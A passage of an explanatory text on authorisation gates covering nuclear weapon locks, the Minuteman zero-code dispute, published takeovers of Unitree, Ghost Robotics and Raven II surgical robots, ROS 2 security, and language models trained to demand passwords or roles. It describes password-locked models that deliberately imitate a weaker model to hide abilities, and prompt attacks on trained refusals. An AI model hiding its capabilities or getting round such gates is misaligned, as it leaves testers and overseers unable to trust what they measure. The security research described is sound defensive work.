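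A pattern with equal numbers of As and Bs can still be produced by accident. A loose live wire swinging between two others could produce ABABAB indefinitely, and would complete an alternating pattern once it started on the right letter. Designers therefore also balance the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB, allow no more than four identical letters in a row, and reject patterns that repeat or are symmetrical. They chose 24 steps partly by calculation and partly by judgement, to leave a margin for unforeseen weaknesses.

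The switch normally allows a single try. Some delivery systems needed a switch that could be reset, but Spray and Cooper warn that allowing retries can only delay unintended operation, not prevent it. One resettable device used 47 steps, and its designers assumed that an electrical fault might cause repeated tries for 30 days. At an illustrative rate of one try a second, that would be about 2.6 million tries. If A and B are equally likely, the total chance of producing the right sequence would be about 1 in 54 million. The resettable device therefore needs nearly twice as many steps as the single-try switch to be about as safe.

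### Strong links and weak links

The switch that recognises a unique signal is called a "strong link". It is part of a barrier that keeps electrical energy away from the components that detonate the weapon, and it has to survive crashes, fires and high voltage. Modern weapons have two strong links. One lets energy through after it receives the human signal, and the other does so when sensors detect the right flight path, so a bomb burning on a runway should activate neither.

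No barrier survives everything, so designers add a "weak link", a component that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails early under stress. A common choice is a capacitor made of materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. In a jet fuel fire, it should fail permanently before the strong link or the barrier does.

The Department of Defense allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a premature nuclear detonation over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in any credible accident. Designers meet the accident limit by requiring each of the two safety subsystems to fail less than once in a thousand accidents. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is less than 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

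The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the two strong links fail independently. If whatever defeats the first also defeats the second one time in ten, the combined risk is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times over the limit. That's why weapons use two different mechanisms with different patterns. The weak link also has to be close enough to the strong link to be exposed to the same heat. In the first generation of these devices, it was sometimes too far away, and Plummer and Greenwood concede that a local hot spot could have compromised the strong link before the weak link failed.

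### Eight zeros

People who work with nuclear weapons talk about the "always/never" rule, which requires that a weapon always work when the president orders it and never otherwise. Every lock helps prevent use without an order but adds some risk that the weapon will fail when ordered, because a code might not arrive during a war or the lock might jam. The best-known story about how the US military dealt with that risk is about the Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in silos in the United States.

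In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, recalled asking Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, about the locks on Minuteman missiles. McNamara said he had personally seen to their installation. Blair told him that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had quietly set the codes to all zeros. McNamara was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged", according to the passage quoted in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*.

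Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the military told Congress nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied with a 1973 technical manual that instructs crews to keep the eight code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions. The launch checklist has no step for entering anything else, so the crew only turned a switch. In 1977 the command fitted new panels that required a code sent to the crew with the launch order.

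Blair's documents are strong evidence against the denial, though it might still be true in a narrow sense. According to the manual, turning the switch released a "secure code" to another panel, so the zeros could have been a setting on the first panel, and a different code could have reached the missile. In either case, the crew would have needed no outside information. The 1977 changes removed the enabling code from the launch centre, according to the command's own history.

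One person could not have started a war just by dialling the zeros. HuffPost points out that a launch also involved simultaneous key turns and verified launch codes. Blair nevertheless calls the 1977 panels the first technical obstacle to an unauthorised launch.

Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused two kinds of lock. A PAL is part of the warhead and protects it after capture, while the Minuteman code controlled the missile. The zeros didn't surprise him, given how much the Pentagon worried about locks preventing legitimate use. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, added that the missile codes were meant to restrain the launch crews. The older safeguard was a pair of keys too far apart for one person to turn, but officers had reportedly worked out how to turn both alone with a spoon and some string. He also thinks politics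 played a part, because senior generals disliked Kennedy and took his order as an insult.

Bellovin attributes the 1977 change to Blair's warnings to Congress. Blair instead cites the command's history, according to which the command wanted to let one crew member sleep on duty and needed a technical safeguard to replace the second person keeping watch. Both may have contributed. If Blair is right, the lock on the missiles had placed no restriction on their operators for some fifteen years before the change.

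### When a lock should destroy what it protects

Self-disabling has a cost that can be set against its benefit. Suppose a fraction *p* of the events that trigger it are real attacks, and that an attacker would succeed with probability *s* if the lock merely refused him. Let *M* be the harm from misuse and *L* the cost of losing the unit. Disabling is worthwhile if

*p* × *s* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

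The right-hand side includes only false alarms, because the owner has already lost any unit that a thief is working on. If one trigger in a hundred is a real attack and half of those attacks would succeed, misuse has to be about 200 times as bad as losing the unit for disabling it to be worthwhile. A nuclear weapon near a vulnerable front line easily meets this condition, because capture is likely, a detonation would be catastrophic, and the country has other weapons.

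A submarine at sea is hard to capture but also hard to reach with a code, so for decades the navy's submarine missiles relied on several keys and the cooperation of most of the crew. The navy added a coded control only in the 1990s.

The claim that losing one unit is tolerable also depends on the units not all failing together. An enemy who can trigger the disabling mechanism from a distance can disable weapons without stealing them, just as a bidder can lock a rival out of an auction without knowing the password. A protective skin that reacts to X-rays, for instance, must not be triggered by those from a nearby nuclear explosion. Leaving the decision to a guard avoids many false alarms, but the guard must be alive and willing to act before the thief gets away.

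Finally, the unit must be harmless once disabled. A disabled bomb in a bunker is about as safe as a bomb can be, but some machines have to keep working during an attack.

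## Robots: checking who gives a command, and stopping safely

A robot takes orders from a phone, a hand-held controller or another computer and turns them into movement. If its authorisation gate admits the wrong person, that person can walk a forty-kilogram machine into somebody. Anyone near a moving robot may also need to stop it, whether or not they have permission to use it, and it has to stop without hurting anyone.

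### One key for every robot

The Chinese company Unitree makes robot dogs and humanoids that are popular with security researchers because they are cheap. The owner connects a new robot to Wi-Fi by using a phone to send it the network's name and password over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. On 20 September 2025 researchers published UniPwn, a way to take over the robots through this set-up step. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), it worked on two robot dogs, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1.

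The phone encrypted a short message with a secret key and the robot decrypted it. If the robot found the word "unitree" inside, it treated the sender as an authorised user. This kind of test is reasonable because a sender without the key has practically no chance of producing a message that decrypts to the right word. But passing it proves only that the sender has the key, and Unitree had built the same key into every robot. Andreas Makris, one of the discoverers, had already posted the key on X in July.

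If everyone shares the same key, the robot can't use it to check who is giving a command. The owner, a previous owner and a stranger who has read the post all send the same proof. The owner also can't shut out one of them by cancelling the key, because it is the only one and her own phone depends on it.

An attempt limit wouldn't have helped either. A key of this length has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many to guess. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which Makris and his fellow discoverer Kevin Finisterre wrote with Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the security company Alias Robotics, puts the effective uncertainty at zero, because the attacker already knows the key. Sharing the key also makes it much more worth stealing. Suppose it takes $10,000 of expert labour to extract a key from one robot. If 10,000 robots share that key, the same work gives the attacker access to all of them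 instead of one, at a cost of a dollar each.

The second mistake came after the gate. The robot passed the Wi-Fi name and password to a program with full control of its computer (root access) without checking that they were only a name and a password. An attacker could put commands there instead, and the robot would run them. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a vulnerability record from Austin Hackers Anonymous, points out that a proper login would have kept strangers out but would still have let any authorised user turn permission to set up Wi-Fi into control of the whole machine, which is a failure of least privilege.

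The official severity score was 7.3 out of 10, based on the attacker needing some existing privileges. AHA! calls this somewhat misleading, since the only privilege required was a published key.

The researchers' public demonstration only rebooted the robot. Makris said that an attacker could instead install a program that sends data out and blocks updates to the robot's built-in software (firmware). One hacked robot could also attack others within Bluetooth range without human help. AHA! imagines a hostage-taker who takes control of a robot sent in by police, then walks it back towards the other robots and takes control of them too. Nobody has reported such an attack, but Nottinghamshire police in England were testing a Go2 at the time, and Makris says they ignored his attempts to warn them.

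Unitree handled the report badly. The researchers first contacted the company in May 2025. AHA! records that in July Unitree said a fix might take years, and IEEE Spectrum reports that Unitree stopped replying that month. Nine days after the publication, Unitree announced that it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. On 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates still didn't fix the flaw. The two statements are compatible, since Unitree hadn't given a date, but owners were left with robots that anyone nearby could take over.

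Mayoral-Vilches advised them to turn off Bluetooth and connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. He added that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which few owners can do.

### A key of its own, for anyone who asked

In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published a new attack on the G1 EDU, the developer version of the humanoid. The robot's design was better in theory. It would give any nearby device an encrypted copy of its key, but only Unitree's servers could decrypt it. The owner's app sent the encrypted copy to the servers, but they returned the usable key to anyone logged in to a Unitree account.

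*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that accounts were free and that the servers authenticated the person correctly but skipped authorisation. They never checked whether the account owned the robot.

With the key, an attacker could reach the robot's Wi-Fi settings and from there exploit a programming error to take full control. Laflamme also showed that one robot could attack the next, though he tested this on only two robots in one room. He warned that an intruder could disable collision detection on a machine weighing about 90 pounds.

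Unitree responded much better this time. It added the ownership check to its servers in July, before Laflamme published, and paid him a bounty. Paganini puts the bounty at $5,000, while Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) puts it at $6,700. Because the check runs on Unitree's servers, the change protected every robot at once, and owners didn't have to install anything.

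After the server fix, an attacker needs either an account bound to that robot or a key he already has, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The fix therefore doesn't stop someone who fetched the robot's key in June. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers firmware up to version 1.5.2 and describes an attack that needs no credentials, which fits the original attack better than what remained possible after July. Fixing the programming errors required new firmware. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. It reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme hasn't checked it.

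Shark's robot vacuum cleaners had a related flaw. Each vacuum had its own digital certificate, a signed file that identified it to the company's cloud service, but the service let any vacuum send commands to others in the same region. A researcher who bought two vacuums used the certificate from one to control the other and, on models with a camera, watch through it. In a day he saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of the corresponding devices replied in a way that suggested they had the command feature. He didn't break into those machines. The manufacturer corrected the permissions on its servers, and the researcher recorded the fix on 20 July 2026.

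*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, describes serious flaws across Unitree's range and notes that people in the field widely treat Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot as the benchmark. Mayoral-Vilches says researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. The published flaws don't by themselves show that Unitree's robots are unusually bad, because a robot that costs too much for researchers to take apart will have few published flaws whatever its quality.

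The same caution applies to the database of robot flaws that the Robotic Hacking Community launched in December 2026. It covers only flaws that people have found and published, so it can't be used to estimate what share of robots is vulnerable. Of its 255 robot-specific records, 167 describe attacks over a network that need no login and no action by the user. Only 127 of the 255, about half, have confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the records for AI software.

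### Commands inside the robot

A robot usually runs many programs that send commands to one another, and those commands need a gate too. ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2) is a widely used framework for connecting such programs, which it calls nodes. Nodes exchange messages on named channels called topics. In the warehouse robot, one node might publish camera images, another might work out a route, and a third might turn the wheels at whatever speed arrives on the speed topic.

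Most ROS 2 systems carry these messages over DDS, an industrial standard for sharing data between programs. Without its security features, any computer that can reach the robot's network and uses the same domain number can join in. The domain number keeps neighbouring systems' messages separate. It isn't a password, and it defaults to 0. A stranger's laptop can therefore publish a speed command and make the wheels turn.

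NIST's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) describes what this can lead to on Unitree's Go2, which also uses DDS internally. An attacker on the same network could join domain 0 without credentials and send a program, which the robot stored and assigned to a button on its controller. When the operator next pressed that button, the program ran with full control, and the assignment survived a reboot. Checking who pressed the button wouldn't have helped, because the operator was entitled to press it. One of Laflamme's attacks on the G1 also needed no login and took only five DDS messages.

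ROS 2 has tools to prevent this. An administrator first creates a certificate authority, a secret key that signs other files so that nodes can check they are genuine. Each node, or group of nodes that share credentials, then gets three things from her:

1. An identity certificate with a matching private key, which the node uses to prove who it is.
2. A signed governance file with rules for the whole domain, such as whether to encrypt messages and whether to admit participants without credentials.
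3. A signed permissions file listing the topics on which this identity may publish or listen.

When two protected nodes meet, each sends its certificate and signs a fresh random value to prove that it holds the private key. An intruder can't reuse a recording of an earlier exchange, because the random value will be different. Each node then checks the other's permissions file and its signature. If the camera may publish images but not speeds, the wheels ignore any speed from the camera, even if an attacker has taken over the camera program. Editing the permissions file breaks its signature, and an attacker could sign a new one only by stealing the authority's key, so the administrator shouldn't leave that key on the robot.

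In principle, this fixes both of Unitree's mistakes, since every part has its own key and each key carries only limited permissions. But the permissions file that the standard tool generates with new credentials allows every topic until an administrator replaces it with a narrower one. Without that change, strangers still can't get in, but the camera can send commands to the wheels.

The system is also off by default, and turning it on takes more than one setting. According to the ROS 2 documentation, the variable ROS_SECURITY_ENABLE switches security on, and ROS_SECURITY_STRATEGY controls what happens to a node whose credentials are missing.

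| Security enabled? | Strategy | Node with credentials | Node without credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (default) | any | runs unprotected | runs unprotected |
| Yes | Permissive (default) | runs protected | runs unprotected |
| Yes | Enforce | runs protected | doesn't start |

Permissive fails open and Enforce fails closed. Permissive is useful while a team is adding credentials to an existing robot a few nodes at a time. It's a poor setting for a finished robot, because a mistyped folder name can leave a node running without protection. If that happens to the wheel node, the protected route planner won't connect to it, but a stranger's unprotected laptop can connect and control the wheels.

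These settings control only the robot's own nodes. An attacker can start whatever he likes on his laptop, but the governance file on the protected nodes keeps him out. He learns little from the refusal, since the handshake fails and no messages arrive. There are also no wrong guesses to count, as a login page counts wrong passwords, because nobody can guess a private key.

The people who run the robot have to issue credentials for each new part and replace them before they expire, and encryption takes some computing time. Under Enforce, if the certificate of the node that reads the obstacle sensor expires overnight, that node won't start in the morning, and the wheels must not move without it. A robot whose gate fails closed needs a rule that it doesn't move when safety information is missing, because otherwise the refusal creates a hazard.

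### Three ways to stop

Engineers have a more exact vocabulary for stopping than "off". The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately, and the machine comes to rest however it can.
- Category 1 uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts their power.
- Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop, but leaves the power on so that the motors can hold it in place.

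Category 0 is the simplest and depends on the fewest working parts. A circular saw needs little more than a category 0 stop and a brake. But if a robot arm is holding an engine part 1.5 metres above the floor when the power goes, and nothing else holds the arm up, the part falls for about 0.55 seconds and lands at about 20 kilometres an hour. Industrial arms therefore have brakes that springs push shut when the electricity fails. Even then, the arm may have pinned somebody against a wall, so rescuers need a way to release the brake.

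A walking robot is harder to stop safely, because it uses its motors to stay upright. If you cut the power to a 90-pound humanoid on a staircase, it falls down the stairs. A Category 1 stop is usually better, because the robot crouches or sits before it loses power. Boston Dynamics gives Spot's operators both an immediate cut and a slower one in which the robot first tries to sit. The immediate cut still matters, because the software that would make the robot sit may be what has failed.

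If a surgical robot has to stop while holding an instrument inside a patient, letting its arm go limp might tear tissue, and so might keeping it rigid while the patient moves. Often the best first response is to hold the arm still. The staff then withdraw the instrument by hand and continue without the robot. They need a release they can operate when the computer has failed, and a surgeon in the room who can take over.

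The emergency stop is the red button on a yellow background that most factory machines have. ISO 13850, the standard that covers it, allows only stop categories 0 and 1. A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so a fault could set them moving again while somebody is reaching into the machine. This rule is awkward for a robot that needs its motors to stay safe, so designers have to add brakes, supports or a safe posture that let it eventually do without power.

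### Why anyone may press the button

An emergency stop does not require a login, because logging in takes time. If a supervisor needs six seconds to find and scan her badge, a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels nine metres before she can stop it. The person closest to the danger may also be a visitor, a cleaner or a stranger who walked in through the loading door, and none of them has a badge.

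This reverses default deny, and it's the right choice because wrongly refusing a stop may mean somebody loses a hand, while wrongly accepting one delays the warehouse by a few minutes. Even a malicious stop does limited harm, provided that stopping is safe. Anyone who presses the button also has to stand next to it, where other people can see them, and can't press a thousand buttons at once.

Unlike stopping, restarting a robot creates movement, so it needs the same permission as any other command to move, and the person giving it has to know that nobody is inside the robot's working area. Under the usual safety standards, releasing the stop button only makes a restart possible, and somebody must then give a separate start command. Technicians who climb into a machine also each hang a personal padlock on the power switch, and the machine can't run until all of them have come out and removed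 their locks. The padlock key is a credential that can't be used remotely.

Designers sometimes put "stop" and "start" behind the same gate because both are messages to the same controller. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes a robot dog used by armed forces whose control system required no login from anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi. An intruder on that network could steer the robot, watch its cameras and send Play, Pause, Stop and emergency stop commands. There's a case for accepting the emergency stop without a login, but not for accepting Play.

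A second Vision 60 flaw let somebody with a modified app join a session unnoticed while the operator was using the robot. A third let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and prevent her from regaining control. Her stop command then fails too, because it travels over the link the attacker has cut. A robot therefore needs at least one stop that doesn't depend on its ordinary network, such as a button on its body or a separate radio. When INCIBE published its advisory in July 2026, nobody had reported a fix.

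### When the stop is the attack

Letting people stop a robot without logging in makes sense if a false stop has minor consequences and the person causing it is nearby. Neither condition held for the robot that researchers at the University of Washington attacked in 2015.

The Raven II is a surgical robot for research. A surgeon sits at a console, watches by video and moves two hand controls. The console sends these movements over a network in a stream of small messages called packets, and the robot's arms copy the movements. Such a system might one day let a surgeon treat a soldier on a distant battlefield, probably over a network that the hospital doesn't control. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci and colleagues (2015) investigated what an attacker on that network could do.

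The researchers had operators move small blocks between pegs, a standard exercise for keyhole surgeons, while they interfered with the connection. In some attacks they delayed, dropped, reordered or changed the operator's packets, which made the arms jerky and the task harder. In others they sent their own packets and took control of the arms. The robot used packet numbers to ignore old packets, but the numbers were predictable and did not verify the sender. The robot treated a correctly formatted packet as if it came from the right person, the same confusion as with the Unitree key.

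The most instructive attack exploited a safety feature that stopped the robot's arms if a command would move them too fast or to a forbidden position. This is a sensible precaution against a software error or a slip of the surgeon's hand, but the researchers could trigger the stop with a single packet containing such a command. Somebody then had to reset the robot, and another packet would stop it again. By repeating this, an attacker could make the operation impossible without moving the arms.

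The attacker has a large advantage. If a reset takes 30 seconds (an invented figure), he needs about 120 packets to keep the robot useless for an hour. A filter that looks for heavy traffic would not detect so few. A stranger using a factory robot's stop button would have to stand beside the robot and press the button 120 times.

Bonaci and colleagues also tested existing security methods against these attacks, and found that encrypting and authenticating the commands countered many of them with little overhead. If a robot inspects a command for dangerous movements before checking who sent it, and stops when it finds one, anybody can stop the robot. Checking the sender first and discarding a stranger's packets without reading further ensures that only an authentic command can set off the stop. The robot can still record the discarded packets and warn the staff about the attack.

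But authentication can't guarantee that packets arrive. A robot that stops when it loses contact with the surgeon will also stop if an attacker jams the link. It has to, because it can't go on cutting without instructions. Designers can only choose how long it waits before stopping. Suppose the console sends 50 packets a second and the robot stops after missing five in a row, or a tenth of a second. If the network loses one packet in a hundred, each independently of the others, a false stop happens about once in six years of continuous use. If the network loses one in ten, a false stop happens about every 37 minutes.

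Waiting for ten missing packets brings this back to about once in seven years, but the robot then takes a fifth of a second to react. An instrument moving at five centimetres a second travels a centimetre in that time, which can be a long way inside a patient. These calculations are also optimistic, because real networks lose packets in bursts. An attacker who can block all the packets defeats either setting, so protection against that attack has to come from what the robot does after it stops and from the people beside the patient.

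The experiments have limits. The Raven II is a laboratory machine, the operators moved blocks rather than tissue, and a commercial surgical robot in the same room as its surgeon is much harder to reach. But the finding about the automatic stop applies to any robot that lets an unauthenticated message trigger a stop that only a person can clear. Work on the same machine continues, and *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) covers how to detect commands that an attacker has injected.

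The robot could refuse a single impossible command, hold its position and stop only if more follow. This makes the attack harder, but an impossible command from the real console may be the first sign that the console is failing, in which case waiting for a second is risky. Stopping at once is probably right for a factory arm, but it's less clear for surgery, where the answer may differ between a stitch and a cut near an artery.

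### What European law requires

Two European Union laws cover most of this ground. One comes from the tradition of machine safety and the other from computer security.

The Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230), which replaces a 2006 directive, has a main application date of 20 January 2027, corrected from 14 January in the original text. It keeps the directive's rules on stopping. A machine must normally have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode and stops the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. The stop must hold until somebody deliberately releases it, and releasing it must permit a restart without causing one. Starting the machine, including after a stop for any reason, requires a deliberate action on a control meant for that purpose.

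The newer duties concern interference. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions in that software. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. An attack using a key posted on social media would be hard to call unforeseeable. A failed wireless control connection must not create a hazard, which rules out a robot that keeps walking when it loses contact with its operator.

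The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers most products with digital elements, from vacuum cleaners to industrial robots. As adopted, it applies in full from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and in a secure default configuration, protect them from unauthorised access, and keep essential functions available during attacks that try to overload the product. During the support period, which is normally at least five years, they must also fix vulnerabilities without delay and publish a policy for handling vulnerability reports.

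These duties would have covered most of what went wrong with the Unitree robots in 2025, including the company's silence. They also make a company that sells a robot built on ROS 2 responsible for how the robot is configured, so it can't defend an open network inside the robot by pointing out that ROS 2 comes with security off by default.

One part of the Act, which has applied since 11 September 2026, requires a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. "Actively exploited" means somebody has used the flaw in an attack. AHA! listed only a demonstration for the 2025 Unitree flaw, so these deadlines wouldn't have applied to it even if they had been in effect.

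The Act has large exceptions. It doesn't apply to medical devices that come under the EU's separate medical rules, which cover most surgical robots, or to products developed exclusively for national security or defence. It also doesn't require manufacturers to redesign what they have already sold. For example, a robot dog that reached the European market in 2025 falls under the reporting duty, but it doesn't have to meet the Act's security requirements unless somebody substantially modifies it after December 2027.

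## Language models trained to demand a password or a role

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it uses billions of stored numbers, called weights, to compute how probable every possible next token is, given the text so far. The same weights hold what it has learned about medicine and about cookery, so there is no separate store of medical knowledge that an administrator could lock like a folder of files.

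A company may want its model to give a doctor a full answer about a prescription drug but refuse an anonymous visitor. One proposal is to build the authorisation gate into the model by training it to answer fully when the prompt contains a valid key or role, and otherwise to refuse or answer like a weaker model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. They wanted to know whether safety testers could uncover hidden abilities.

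Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *SudoLM* that the obvious alternatives have drawbacks. A company could train one model for doctors and another for everyone else, but it would have to maintain both. It could instead leave the model unchanged and filter its answers. But a model with no information about who is asking will mix restricted and public facts in one answer, and the filter then has to discard the whole answer, even if the public facts would have been enough.

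### SudoLM: one key and two levels

SudoLM is named after sudo, the command that runs a program with administrator rights on many computers. Its key is a string of ten tokens picked at random from the model's vocabulary. An authorised user puts the key in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the question. Llama 2, one of the models in the experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, possible keys.

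Liu and colleagues first divide what the model knows into privileged and public knowledge. In their main experiment, medicine is privileged, and the training questions come from about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors on an online forum, a fifth of which they kept for testing. They then give each question two answers and mark which one the model should prefer:

| Question | Key in the prompt? | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
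|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | yes | full answer | refusal |
| Medical | no | refusal | full answer |
| Anything else | no | full answer | refusal |

The training method, direct preference optimisation, compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before this training. For a question *x* with key *k*, preferred answer *a* and rejected answer *b*, it minimises

loss = −log σ( β log [*f*(*a* | *k*, *x*) / *f*₀(*a* | *k*, *x*)] − β log [*f*(*b* | *k*, *x*) / *f*₀(*b* | *k*, *x*)] ).

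Here *f* is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and *f*₀ is the probability the frozen copy assigns to it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the changes count. If the prompt has no key, the formula omits *k*.

At the start the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely and the rejected answer a tenth as likely, the number inside σ becomes 0.1 × (2.30 + 2.30) = 0.46, and the loss falls to about 0.49. Further training makes the rejected answer even less likely but never rules it out, so the loss keeps falling without reaching zero.

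The published accuracy figures for the medical test, with Llama 3 as the base model, imply that SudoLM answered every question it should have and about one in 200 of those it should have refused. With the key, its medical answers scored 92.5 out of 100, compared with 91.8 for a model trained in the ordinary way on the same data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, fell slightly, from 65.2% to 63.9%.

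A narrower test went less well. The researchers taught the model facts about 200 invented authors, 20 of them privileged. Llama 3 scored 94.75% for accuracy, but a model that refused every privileged question, with or without the key, would score 90.91%. Llama 3 should have refused only 400 of the 4,400 test questions, and the published rates imply that it answered about 43 of those. It also refused nearly 5% of the questions it should have answered.

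To test how the models respond to probing, Liu and colleagues tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and every model refused every time. This is reassuring evidence that the models don't match keys loosely, but thirty guesses were very unlikely to find one key among 10⁴⁵ possibilities. A real attacker would be more likely to reword the question or get the key from someone who has it.

All authorised users share one SudoLM key, so it has the same weakness as the key that Unitree built into every robot. To shut out one user, the model's developer would have to retrain it and issue a new key to everyone else. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed key and the limit of two access levels are weaknesses. The model also can't count failed attempts across conversations, because its weights don't change between them, so the service around it has to limit attempts.

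*sudoLLM*, a separate project with a similar name by Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, identifies the user instead of handing out a key. It subtly alters each query to signal that user's rights, and the model is trained to respond to the signal.

### Writing the decision before the answer

Most organisations need more than two levels of access. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the secret key with permission labels, such as "biology" or the title of a document. The service looks up the user's labels and writes them into the system prompt, so the user has nothing to type or leak.

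Call the user's set of labels *U*. A request may need labels for the subject of the question, for any documents that come with it, and for any tools the model would use. Call all of these together *R*. The policy function is then

φ(*R*, *U*) = 1 if every label in *R* is also in *U*, and 0 otherwise.

If φ is 1 the model should answer, and if φ is 0 it should refuse. Before doing either, it must write out which labels the request needs, which labels the user has, and whether they match. If a user with only the biology label asks about chemistry, the model writes that the question is about chemistry, that the user has permission for biology, and that these don't match. It then begins its reply with "Sorry". Because a language model bases each new token on the text so far, the written decision influences the answer.

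The training data contains three kinds of example. In some, the user has all the required labels, and the model learns to write "match" and answer. In others, the user has real labels, but not the ones required. In the rest, the user has only a "public" label, and the model should always refuse. Training makes the correct reasoning and reply more probable as one continuous text.

Li and colleagues tested the method on three small models and five sets of tasks. One was WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. On WMDP, Llama 3.1 scored 67.8% for authorised users, slightly below the 68.2% it scored after ordinary training. The drop was larger on MMLU, where the models had to distinguish 57 labels. Llama's score fell from 69.5% to 62.9%, and Mistral's from 67.3% to 57.0%.

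The refusals held up well against prompts designed to get around them, such as claims of expert endorsement and requests to answer in an unusual style. When the user had the wrong label, no attack succeeded on more than two of the 732 questions (0.27%). The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, did worse with users who had no permission at all. It failed to refuse 6.5% of their questions when there was no attack, and 9.1% under one of the attacks.

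These figures depend on a crude test. The researchers counted any reply containing the word "Sorry" as a refusal, so they would have missed cases where a model apologised and then gave the answer. They would also have counted harmless nonsense as a successful attack if it didn't contain "Sorry".

They also report that their version of SudoLM failed badly, with the Qwen model answering 100% of questions from users with the wrong label. This is weak evidence about the original, because their version used labels instead of a secret key, and SudoLM was not designed to distinguish between labels. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, may also have been too low at 5 × 10⁻⁶. Their own method had failed to learn the distinction at twice that rate, though the two methods train differently enough that this may not explain the result.

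The written reasoning seems to control the answer. When Li and colleagues inserted a false "mismatch" into the reasoning for legitimate requests, the refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%. They don't report the opposite experiment, inserting a false "match" for requests the model should refuse. That experiment matters more for security, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer controls all the text it reads, including the "match" or "mismatch" decision in its reasoning.

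One line of ordinary code can compare two sets of labels correctly every time. A language model is needed only to work out which labels a question requires, and a cleverly worded question can mislead it at that step.

### A payroll table and two roles

Databases are a good place to test trained permissions, because anyone can check exactly what a request touches. Take this payroll table:

| name | department | salary |
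|---|---|---|
| Ines | Sales | 52,000 |
| Tomas | Sales | 47,000 |
| Ruth | Legal | 61,000 |

A payroll officer may read all three columns, while a team leader may read only the names and departments. Both ask an AI assistant, "Who is the best-paid person in Sales?" The assistant translates the question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases:

`SELECT name FROM payroll WHERE department = 'Sales' ORDER BY salary DESC LIMIT 1`

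The query uses the name, department and salary columns. The payroll officer may read all three, so the assistant should give her the answer, "Ines". The team leader may not read salaries, so the assistant should refuse him. If he asks how many people work in Sales, the assistant should answer "two", because that query needs only the department column.

The answer to the first question contains no salary, so a filter that searched answers for salary figures would let it through, and the team leader would learn that Ines earns more than Tomas. With enough such questions, he could rank the whole company by pay. The gate therefore has to check which data the assistant uses, as well as what it displays.

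In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) built a large test of this kind from Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions and databases. They gave each of 233 databases four roles, ranging from one that could read everything to one that could see only a few harmless tables. This produced about 55,000 questions, each paired with the correct decision, permit or deny.

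In the simplest of the three designs compared, a model reads the question and the role's permissions, then either writes the SQL or replies "Access Denied". In the two-step design, one model writes the SQL without considering permissions, and another checks that SQL against them. The third design uses a model fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of permitted and denied requests from Spider.

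They scored the refusals with F1, which combines two proportions into a number between 0 and 1: how many of the refusals were right, and how many of the requests that needed refusing got refused. The scores for the two models that went through all three designs, with no worked examples in the prompts, were:

| Design | Llama 3.1, Spider | Llama 3.1, BIRD | Mistral, Spider | Mistral, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
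| One prompt | 0.713 | 0.633 | 0.599 | 0.552 |
| Two steps | 0.871 | 0.839 | 0.874 | 0.816 |
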